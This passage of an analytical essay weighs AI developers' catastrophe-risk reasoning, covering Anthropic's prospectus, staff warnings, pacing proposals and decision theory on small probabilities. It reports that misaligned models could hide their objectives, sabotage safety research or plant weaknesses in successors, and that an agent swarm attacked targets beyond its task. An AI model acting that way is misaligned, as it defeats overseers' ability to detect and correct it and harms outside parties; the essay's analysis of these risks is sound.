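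Amodei calls the way Anthropic is supposed to do this a "Race to the Top". The company adopts a responsible practice, which attracts good recruits, and he asks them to tell the employers they turn down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The recruiting story is a believable account of how safety practices spread. Judging whether Anthropic lowers the risk overall also requires an estimate of how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of the company, and Amodei cites its track record without giving one.

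### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors may therefore legally take harm to outsiders into account, which should make it easier for them to give full weight to a possible catastrophe.

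American securities law also requires a company to list whatever might hurt its investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or about 28%. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its own filing, or at most 15%.

The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of its concern about extinction. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the second longest, at 50,400, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing firm. Few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction, so some of the length must come from the way lawyers now write these documents. Many of Anthropic's pages also cover ordinary business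 problems, such as losing important staff, running short of computing power and depending on a few large customers. Musk has given odds of catastrophe similar to Amodei's, regardless of how long SpaceX's list of risks is.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central warning: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic concedes elsewhere in the filing that its existing safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them.

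According to Ortutay, the company also warns that as AI does more of the research, its models could improve so quickly that progress goes "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Nolan quotes passages that help explain how this might happen. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes a large share of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from its developers', could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or plant weaknesses in the training of its successors. Models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques by hiding their objectives, so the company's measurements of their alignment may become less reliable as they grow more capable.

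The passages about benefits are equally sweeping. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026), a blog post about the filing and the accompanying founders' letter, quotes the company's belief that AI will "profoundly accelerate" biology and medicine, and may cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and the major infectious diseases. According to ABC News, Anthropic also expects AI to change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. The founders write in their letter that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Anthropic acknowledges that preventing the harms partly conflicts with a for-profit company's incentives.

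None of these passages gives a probability for either the gains or the catastrophe. But Anthropic writes that "we believe" the economic transformation will happen, and that "concerns have been raised" about existential risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as routine, and plays down the danger considerably. He seems right about the wording. A reader of the filing alone would be unlikely to guess that the chief executive has put the risk of a civilisational catastrophe at up to 25%.

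The filing's wording is weak evidence of what the directors think, because lawyers have strong reasons to shape it. Listing a danger gives a company some protection if shareholders later sue, which is a reason to list everything, but a blunt prediction of disaster would be awkward in a document meant to sell shares. Seven weeks before the filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would recast catastrophe as regulatory trouble, reputational damage and legal liability. The prediction was about half right, because the filing's central warning explicitly mentions the risk to humanity. But after warning that models might advance faster than safety measures, the filing does turn to regulation and reputation, and it also discusses whether insurers could cover a catastrophe.

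### "Gambling with our lives"

Several Anthropic employees had been much blunter in September. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people developing the technology "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

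People often suspect that such warnings are advertisements, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon had little to gain from advertising Anthropic, since he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. In his post, which Newport reproduces in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Some accounts shortened his timeframe to "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of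 ten. Many headlines also left out his caveat, which State of AI includes, that the risk from current models is low and that he was worried about future systems able to improve themselves.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed with him.

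Coxon and the colleagues who answered him all believe in the danger but disagree about what to do. Coxon anticipated the question of why people who believe this keep building. His answer for OpenAI was that many people there have not deeply internalised what is at stake. If so, they are underweighting the danger, because they would accept its probability if asked but it has little effect on what they do. He was kinder about Anthropic. According to State of AI, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Someone in that position may give the possible loss its full weight and still conclude that leaving would not prevent it.

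Coxon's claims about his colleagues' state of mind are one person's impression, and Fortune (2026) treats his posts as another doomsday message that leaves the public anxious and unsure what to do. Hubinger's agreement is stronger evidence, because he spoke under his own name and against his employer's interest, a few weeks before the company filed to sell shares. But it is evidence only of what he believes. Nobody can check a personal estimate of an unprecedented event against past cases, and other researchers put the probability close to zero.

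Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. But he considers agents dangerous when developers equip them with hacking tools and leave them running for days without supervision or proper limits. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on such agents tomorrow and lose almost none of their expected revenue, since most of what customers want from AI doesn't require them.

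This is a serious objection to the developers' calculation, and it holds even if AI poses no risk of extinction. If the gains and the dangers come from different systems, the prospect of curing cancer is no reason to accept the risk from the dangerous ones. Developers could answer that finding cures will also require agents that work for long periods with little supervision. They may be right, but they would have to make that case for each kind of system, because "AI" as a whole is too broad to weigh.

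### What Anthropic is prepared to give up

Amodei has recently argued for a slowdown and given numbers for it, which makes it easier to see how much he would give up for safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since the summer, AI had begun to do much more of the work of building the next generation of AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to improve alignment.

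In November he proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin on its own with a 14-day wait, as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop it. In that case, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, about the lower half of the range that Amodei thinks could make a great difference. Anthropic's voluntary wait would therefore add about a sixth to a quarter as much time as the law. Even this overstates the delay, because the company's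 staff and older models could keep improving AI during the wait.

Amodei says that a delay of a year or two, observed by every leading developer, would greatly reduce a danger he has put at 10% to 25%. His company, Anthropic, has volunteered for only a few weeks. This does not necessarily show that he underweights the danger, because if Anthropic waited alone, its rivals would keep going, and the world might gain very little time while losing the influence of a developer that takes the danger seriously. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus in much the same way. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone except in small ways, and that its business plan depends on having AI improve AI, because the company says it would otherwise lose to its competitors.

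Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever anyone else does. But a delay that handed the lead to a more reckless company could make things worse. Anthropic's defence still relies on the judgements that it is more careful than its rivals and that its absence would hardly slow them, both of which suit its interests. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That condition would not require Anthropic to stop if it believed safe AI was possible but saw a 25% chance of failing to build it.

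Amodei, at least, has taken the risk into account by publishing an estimate of it, calling for a law that would slow his own company, and accepting a small sacrifice before any law requires it. He appears to be weighing the danger and judging that Anthropic's continued work improves the outcome, though he could be badly wrong about that. The evidence for this would be weaker if OpenAI and Google agreed to wait 90 days and Anthropic still insisted on 14, because Anthropic could no longer blame its rivals.

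## Whether a decision rule may weigh unlikely gains and unlikely losses differently

An actor who counts a possible catastrophe for less than an equally large and equally likely gain could defend this by adopting a decision rule that openly gives more weight to gains. A cautious person could instead adopt a rule that gives more weight to losses. Philosophers have examined both kinds of rule, mostly in debates about how much very small probabilities should count. Rules that give more weight to losses are somewhat easier to defend.

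### Positive and negative fanaticism

Because expected value multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability, a large enough prize can make up for any odds, however long. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it separately for gains and for losses:

- Positive fanaticism: take any finite good x and any probability p above zero. Some finite good y is large enough that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
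- Negative fanaticism: take any finite loss x and any probability p above zero. Some finite loss y is large enough that a chance p of y is worse than x for certain.

Russell's everyday example of avoiding an unlikely loss is a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday because she might give her grandfather COVID-19. She is probably disappointing her mother for nothing, but most people would think her sensible. A negative fanatic reasons the same way about a one-in-a-trillion chance, or any smaller one, if the possible harm is large enough. A person can worry about a 10% chance of catastrophe or invest in a 2% chance of success without being a fanatic.

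The definitions don't specify how large y has to be. Someone can therefore hold both doctrines and still treat unlikely gains and unlikely losses differently, by requiring a much larger gain than loss before a given small probability changes their decision.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of choices that each seem sensible leads to positive fanaticism. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so she keeps accepting. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

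Any theory that ranks gambles must therefore have one of three awkward implications. Under a reckless theory, the final ticket is acceptable, which makes the theory nearly the same as positive fanaticism. Under a timid theory, one of the trades is unacceptable, so at some point no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Under a non-transitive theory, every trade is acceptable but the whole series is not, so A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

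The same puzzle arises for harms. Suppose someone starts with a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of suffering 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years of agony. The devil repeatedly offers to cut the sentence to a tenth of its length if she accepts a probability about 0.1% higher. Each offer looks like a bargain, but after accepting 50,000 of them she faces a year of agony for certain. A negatively reckless theory implies that she should accept every offer, while a negatively timid theory implies that she should refuse one of them because it would slightly raise the probability of suffering, even though it would greatly shorten the sentence.

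Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness and timidity about as counterintuitive for harms as for gains, but they think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms. In expected utility theory, timidity about gains requires an upper limit on utility, and timidity about harms requires a lower one. Further happy years could conceivably add almost nothing to a very long life. Beckstead and Thomas doubt even this, but they find it harder to believe that extra years of misery become less and less bad.

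A lower limit on utility also encourages reckless gambling once things are bad enough. Suppose utility is 0 if nobody dies, −99 if a million people die, and never below −100. A gamble with a 98% chance of a billion deaths and a 2% chance of none has an expected utility of at least −98. It therefore ranks above a million certain deaths, although its expected number of deaths is 980 times as high. Someone who regards human extinction as hardly worse than an ordinary disaster is using a scale roughly like this one.

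### Holding one form without the other

Logic alone doesn't require anyone who accepts fanaticism about unlikely gains to accept it about unlikely losses, but it is natural to accept both or neither. Russell points out that if huge numbers of happy people can justify a long shot, huge numbers of suffering people are a corresponding evil. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, treats the two forms of fanaticism as halves of one doctrine, which she calls probability fanaticism.

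Russell gives a utility scale that shows how they can come apart. Let n be the number of happy lives, with negative numbers standing for unhappy ones, and let

U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ

With no lives, utility is −1. One happy life raises it to −0.5 and two raise it to −0.25, but no number of happy lives can raise it to zero. Unhappy lives can lower it without limit, with one lowering it to −2 and ten to −1,024. On this scale, a one-in-a-million chance of 20 unhappy lives is worse than one unhappy life for certain, but no number of happy lives at a probability of 50% or less is better than one happy life for certain. A person with this scale is therefore a negative fanatic but not a positive one.

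The scale has some justification in Background Independence, a principle Russell wants rankings to satisfy. It means that adding the same fixed set of distant lives to every option leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose someone prefers one happy life for certain to an even chance of zero or two. Under this principle, subtracting any number of lives from every outcome leaves her preference unchanged, so she must show the same caution at every level. Her utility curve therefore keeps bending downwards however bad things get, and has no lower limit.

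Russell proves a more general result, that Background Independence and several other principles together imply at least one form of fanaticism, though they do not determine which. One of these principles, stochastic dominance, ranks one gamble above another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some. Under the sure-thing principle, we ignore events in which the two options being compared are equally good. The proof also assumes that large enough changes in one place can always offset changes elsewhere, and that a coin toss between a good outcome and a bad one is always good, bad or neutral.

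A further principle is that every gain has a loss that exactly offsets it, and every loss has such a gain. It would force an expected-utility maximiser who accepts one form of fanaticism to accept both, because if gains had no limit, losses could have none either. Russell's scale breaks this principle, because no number of happy lives on heads makes up for one unhappy life on tails. Anyone who wants to be a fanatic on one side only has to reject the principle, and the reasons for rejecting it will be ethical.

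### The case for fanaticism and the case against its opposite

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) accepts the conclusion that most people find absurd. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research into a strange form of computing. The research has a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is better, and he defends similar bets on large finite numbers of lives.

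He gives little weight to the intuition that this is mad, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

One of Wilkinson's main arguments presents his opponent with a dilemma. Suppose that no prize, however large, is better at odds of one in a million than some particular good for certain. If such a prize can still be better than a smaller good for certain, then multiplying every outcome by the same number can reverse the ranking, which Wilkinson finds incoherent because he assumes that each additional life is worth as much as the last. If it can't, then even the most trivial good for certain is at least as good as any prize at one in a million. In that case there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like,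 such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial good at the higher one. Nearly the same reasoning applies to harms.

Wilkinson's last argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, which no present choice can affect. Suppose someone cares about the total value of history and is very uncertain how well life went there. If her uncertainty is wide enough, adding it to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. By stochastic dominance, she should now prefer the long shot. But if she rejects fanaticism, she will stop preferring it once archaeologists settle the facts, whatever they find. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational for her to hold a judgement she already knows further research would overturn.

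Russell shows that this argument undermines itself. It relies on a principle called Negative Reflection, which says that if A would not be better than B whatever you learned, A is not better than B now. ("Negative" refers to "not better", not to harms.) A fanatic can construct a gamble, from ever larger prizes at ever smaller probabilities, that is better than every prize it could yield. An independent gamble with slightly larger prizes is better still, by stochastic dominance. But whichever prize she learned the independent gamble had yielded, she would rather have the original gamble. So stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together rule out positive fanaticism, a result that Kosonen also presents. Both principles stay the same when gains and losses are swapped, so they also rule out negative fanaticism.

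This doesn't prove Wilkinson's conclusion false, since a fanatic can give up Negative Reflection. Russell is undecided because every consistent view he examines has strange consequences.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that forbidding fanatical choices is also a mistake. Tarsney points out that real decisions rarely offer a choice between a certain outcome and a small chance of a better one. For example, a donor who funds work to prevent extinction might very slightly lower a probability that was already between zero and one. He therefore defines anti-fanaticism as a requirement always to prefer some guaranteed improvement to a small enough shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however much better the good outcome is.

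The problem with this requirement arises even with just three equally likely states of the world. Each number below is the number of times someone has applied the same improvement to an outcome.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds one improvement in every state and then removes four in a single state. A person who considers a one-third shift in probability too small to outweigh a sure improvement will prefer B to A, C to B and D to C. But D is worse than A in every state, so she must also prefer A to D, which makes her preferences circular. With a threshold of one in a million, the argument would require a million states and a longer cycle, but her preferences would still be circular. Tarsney's argument also works in reverse for harms.

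Tarsney concludes that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should adopt a middle view, on which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite and people may leave some of these comparisons unsettled. He doesn't claim to have refuted fanaticism. The middle view seems to let someone pursue unlikely gains less eagerly than they avoid unlikely disasters, or the reverse, as long as their choices don't form a cycle. But it offers no reason to prefer either pattern.

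### A limit on one side only

The first way to build unequal treatment into a decision rule is to limit utility on one side. A limit on gains alone, as in Russell's scale, makes unlikely catastrophes count for more. To favour gains, someone could reverse the scale and use 2ⁿ. No loss could then lower utility from 1 to below zero, while gains could raise it without limit. A one-in-a-million chance of 20 happy lives would be better than one happy life for certain. No disaster with a probability of 50% or less would be worse than one unhappy life for certain.

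This reversed scale would justify the treatment of catastrophe that critics object to, but it is the hardest to believe, because it requires misery to matter less as it spreads. Some people think that additional happiness eventually adds little value but additional suffering always matters. A limit on gains alone fits that view, but it also has odd results. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years isn't worth one extra second of misery on tails.

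Uncertainty about ethics makes a one-sided limit harder to keep. Beckstead and Thomas show that if a person weighs several moral theories by expected utility, and prefers whatever all of them prefer, her own scale of value is a weighted sum of theirs. If one theory has no upper limit on the value of good outcomes, the sum has none either, and the same is true of lower limits. A developer who was 95% confident that the badness of a catastrophe had a limit would still have to choose as though it had none. Beckstead and Thomas recognise that this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty some other way.

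### Ignoring small probabilities on one side only

Someone could instead ignore small probabilities of loss while counting small probabilities of gain. In the earlier example of a project that costs 10 and has a 2% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 2% chance of losing 1,000, treating any loss with a probability below 2.5% as impossible raises the value from −10 to +10.

A simple threshold of this kind is unworkable even when it applies to both gains and losses, because anyone can divide a likely outcome into versions so detailed that each one falls below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version that sets aside the very best and very worst results of each gamble, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. Someone could easily set aside only the best or only the worst results, but they would need a reason to do so.

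The usual reasons for ignoring tiny probabilities apply equally to gains and losses. Wilkinson discusses an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Smith that people cannot measure probabilities exactly, so a reasonable rule must let them treat a tiny probability as zero. An investor who cannot tell a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction from zero cannot do so for an equally small chance of utopia. Wilkinson also doubts Smith's argument, because if people may ignore any probability below some threshold, the same tolerance for imprecision should let them ignore one slightly above it, and so on until they may ignore every probability.

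Discounting only the losses also has an especially ugly result near the probability threshold. A person who follows this rule never considers 10⁸⁰ terrible lives at a probability just below the threshold worse than one terrible life at a probability just above it. Small risks add up, so a person who ignores a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster a thousand times runs a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

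No ordinary threshold for ignoring small probabilities would let people who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% or more ignore either the catastrophe or small reductions in its probability. Tarsney shows that a person who ignores the tails will still make large sacrifices to lower the chance of extinction from 50% to very slightly less, because that change is far from both tails. Anyone who wants to discount the danger on these grounds needs to argue first that it is extremely unlikely.

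### Extra weight for the worst or the best outcomes

Risk-weighted expected utility lets a person care about where an outcome ranks in a gamble as well as how likely it is. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed it from earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting at least that better outcome, and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

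Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of catastrophe, with utility −100, and a 10% chance of utopia, with utility +100. Otherwise the utility is 0. There is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 10% chance of reaching utopia, so

REU = −100 + r(0.9) × 100 + r(0.1) × 100

| Attitude to risk | Weight on utopia | Weight on catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
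| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 0.01 | 0.19 | −18 |
| Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p | 0.32 | 0.05 | about +26 |

Three people could therefore agree about every probability and utility and still disagree about whether to build. Both unequal rules change the weight on utopia more than the weight on catastrophe. The cautious person gives catastrophe nearly twice the weight its probability warrants, and gives utopia a tenth of the weight its probability warrants. The risk-seeker roughly halves the weight on catastrophe and triples the weight on utopia.

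This theory gives an enthusiast the best chance of answering the charge of inconsistency. Under the square-root rule, the project that was worth −10 is worth about +121. The risk-seeker also values a 2% chance of gaining 1,000 at about 141, but values removing a 2% chance of losing 1,000 at only about 10. This difference follows from a rule the risk-seeker can state in advance, though a critic would normally take it as clear evidence of underweighting losses.

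The executive would have to follow the rule in the rest of his life, though. If his utility rises in proportion to money, he should pay up to $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, even though that chance is worth only $1 on average. If he turns down bets like that and fully insures his house, he doesn't have this attitude to risk, and he can't adopt it just for AI.

Risk weighting also doesn't eliminate fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a chance p of a prize is worth r(p) times the prize's utility, which can still grow without limit if utility can. At odds of one in a thousand, the cautious person above prefers the gamble to a sure gain only if the prize is more than a million times as large. But she prefers a sure loss to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger one once the larger loss is more than about 500 times as large. If her utility has no limit in either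 direction, she is both a positive and a negative fanatic, but unlikely losses change her choices at much smaller stakes than unlikely gains do.

### Caution and human extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a cautious decision rule can recommend hastening extinction rather than preventing it, because extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. His model has four futures, with utility measured in years of extremely happy human life.

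| Future | Utility | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or raise it by the same amount, and the probabilities of the other outcomes adjust in proportion. Lowering it adds about a billion units of expected utility. But preventing extinction makes both the happy and the miserable long futures more likely, and a cautious person gives far more weight to the miserable one. Applying the risk function r(p) = p² to Pettigrew's figures reverses the result, so that raising the probability of extinction adds about 18 million units and lowering it subtracts about as much.

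The reversal depends on the probability of the long miserable future, which nobody can estimate with any confidence. If that probability were one in 100 million, the two interventions would be almost equally good under this cautious rule, and if it were lower, preventing extinction would be better. Pettigrew leaves open whether people should accept the conclusion or reject the ethical assumptions that lead to it.

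He suggests two ways in which attitudes to risk might affect moral choices. Each person might apply their own attitude, or everyone might apply a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected, perhaps with more weight on the cautious ones. Since most populations are risk-averse on the whole, the second approach would stop an unusually bold developer from imposing his taste for risk on everyone else.

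Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh replied to this kind of argument in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024). They question whether morality requires us to take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They also raise the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who will exist, and different policies may produce people with different attitudes to risk, so there is no fixed future population to defer to. They add that we should not work to hasten extinction even if a good deal of caution is justified. Their objection is strongest for people not yet born, so a developer would need further justification for exposing the present population to a risk that most of them would refuse.

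### How people actually treat small chances

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose, not how they ought to. In one of their hypothetical choices, 72% of respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. People overweighted the small chance both times, which helps explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

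In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of these effects from the choices of 25 graduate students. By their estimates, people treat a 1% chance of a gain as if it were about 5.5%, and a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%. But a loss also feels about 2.25 times as bad as an equal gain feels good, so a 1% chance of a loss counts about 1.6 times as much as a 1% chance of an equal gain.

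People don't always overweight small chances. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. An executive who ignores a small chance of disaster may therefore be making a common mistake. Prospect theory does not justify this mistake, and if he has simply rounded all small chances down to zero, it would predict that he ignores small chances of success too.

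### Which differences have a defence

The best reason for treating unlikely gains and unlikely losses differently is the ethical view that additional suffering and death may matter just as much at a vast scale, even if additional happiness does not. This favours attention to losses, but anyone who accepts it without limit becomes a negative fanatic and might have to give up almost any benefit to avoid an absurdly unlikely disaster. A very high but finite limit on how bad an outcome can be considered would avoid that, though it would cause some timidity about disasters near the limit.

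A taste for risk is a consistent defence of favouring gains, but a weak one for someone choosing on behalf of millions of others. He would have to show that he follows the same rule elsewhere and explain why his preferences should bind the people exposed to the danger. No investor or developer quoted so far has claimed to follow such a rule. Most defend their decisions by arguing about how likely or large the outcomes are, or what difference their own company makes, and ordinary expected value calculations can already account for all of these factors.

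## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and small probabilities on both sides

An investor may dismiss the fear of extinction as Pascalian, and a sceptic may dismiss the investor's hopes of superintelligence the same way. Calling an argument Pascalian can mean that the probability is too small to count, that one person's choice barely affects it, that an opposite possibility cancels it out, or that nobody knows what it is. These objections have different answers. Anyone who uses one of them against the fear of catastrophe also has to accept its consequences for the hope of abundance.

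### The wager and the mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God is a good bet even for someone who cannot tell whether God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents his main argument as a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | f₁ |
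| Bet against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, the expected utility of betting on God is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

while the expected utility of betting against him is finite. The size of p makes no difference as long as it is above zero.

The infinite value in this table is a gain. Philosophers disagree about whether the unbeliever's misery, f₂, should be an infinite loss. Some think Pascal had eternal damnation in mind, but he wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect, which suggests a finite loss. The wager favors belief either way. One can turn it into an argument for building AI by replacing God with a superintelligence that abolishes death, or into an argument against building AI by replacing God with one that kills everyone. The table supports both conclusions equally well, which is a good reason to distrust it.

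Pascal's mugging creates the same problem without infinities. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a compact notation for enormous numbers: 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The standard formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable as its description gets longer, but a number like this takes only a few symbols to describe, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI designed to multiply the stakes by the probability would pay, because it would have no sense of the absurd to stop it.

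In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun makes Pascal a promise instead of a threat. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

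Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists more sensibly. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would pay him back ten times his money, but a much lower chance that he would pay back 2,000 times as much, since bigger promises deserve less belief. The mugger gets round this by claiming powers that would make every promise easy to keep. An AI company would do something similar if it kept adding benefits to its forecast, from cures to abundance to immortality, without lowering the probability, because it assumed a superintelligence could do anything. A pessimist can make the same mistake by predicting ever worse fates without lowering their probability.

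### When the probability is too small

Safety regulators have had to decide how small a risk must be before people can stop worrying about it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggests as a guideline that an annual risk of death below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. When someone imposes a risk on the public for the good of society, HSE puts the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year. It also advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's annual risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000.

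Aircraft designers work with much smaller numbers. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls for catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and for no single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 failures could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a probability of one in a billion per hour. Engineers aren't called Pascalian for guarding against such unlikely failures, because airlines fly so many hours that tiny rates add up.

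The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced some of the lowest estimates of AI risk from a careful forecasting exercise. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the results. In late 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to change one another's minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, these estimates and Hubinger's minimum of 10% within a decade can be compared with HSE's guidelines.

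| Annual risk of death to one person | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| HSE: broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE: advises against most new housing | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI extinction, median superforecaster | 1 in 20,000 |
| HSE: limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI extinction, median AI expert | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI extinction, Hubinger's minimum | 1 in 95 |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 50 times the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. HSE would tolerate a risk of that size in return for benefits, but only if the people responsible had assessed it properly and reduced it as far as was reasonably practicable. Under another HSE guideline, the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The superforecasters' figure is about a quarter of that, but for an event that would kill eight billion. HSE wrote these guidelines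 for sites such as chemical works, so they don't determine what to do about AI, but they show that people routinely act on much smaller risks.

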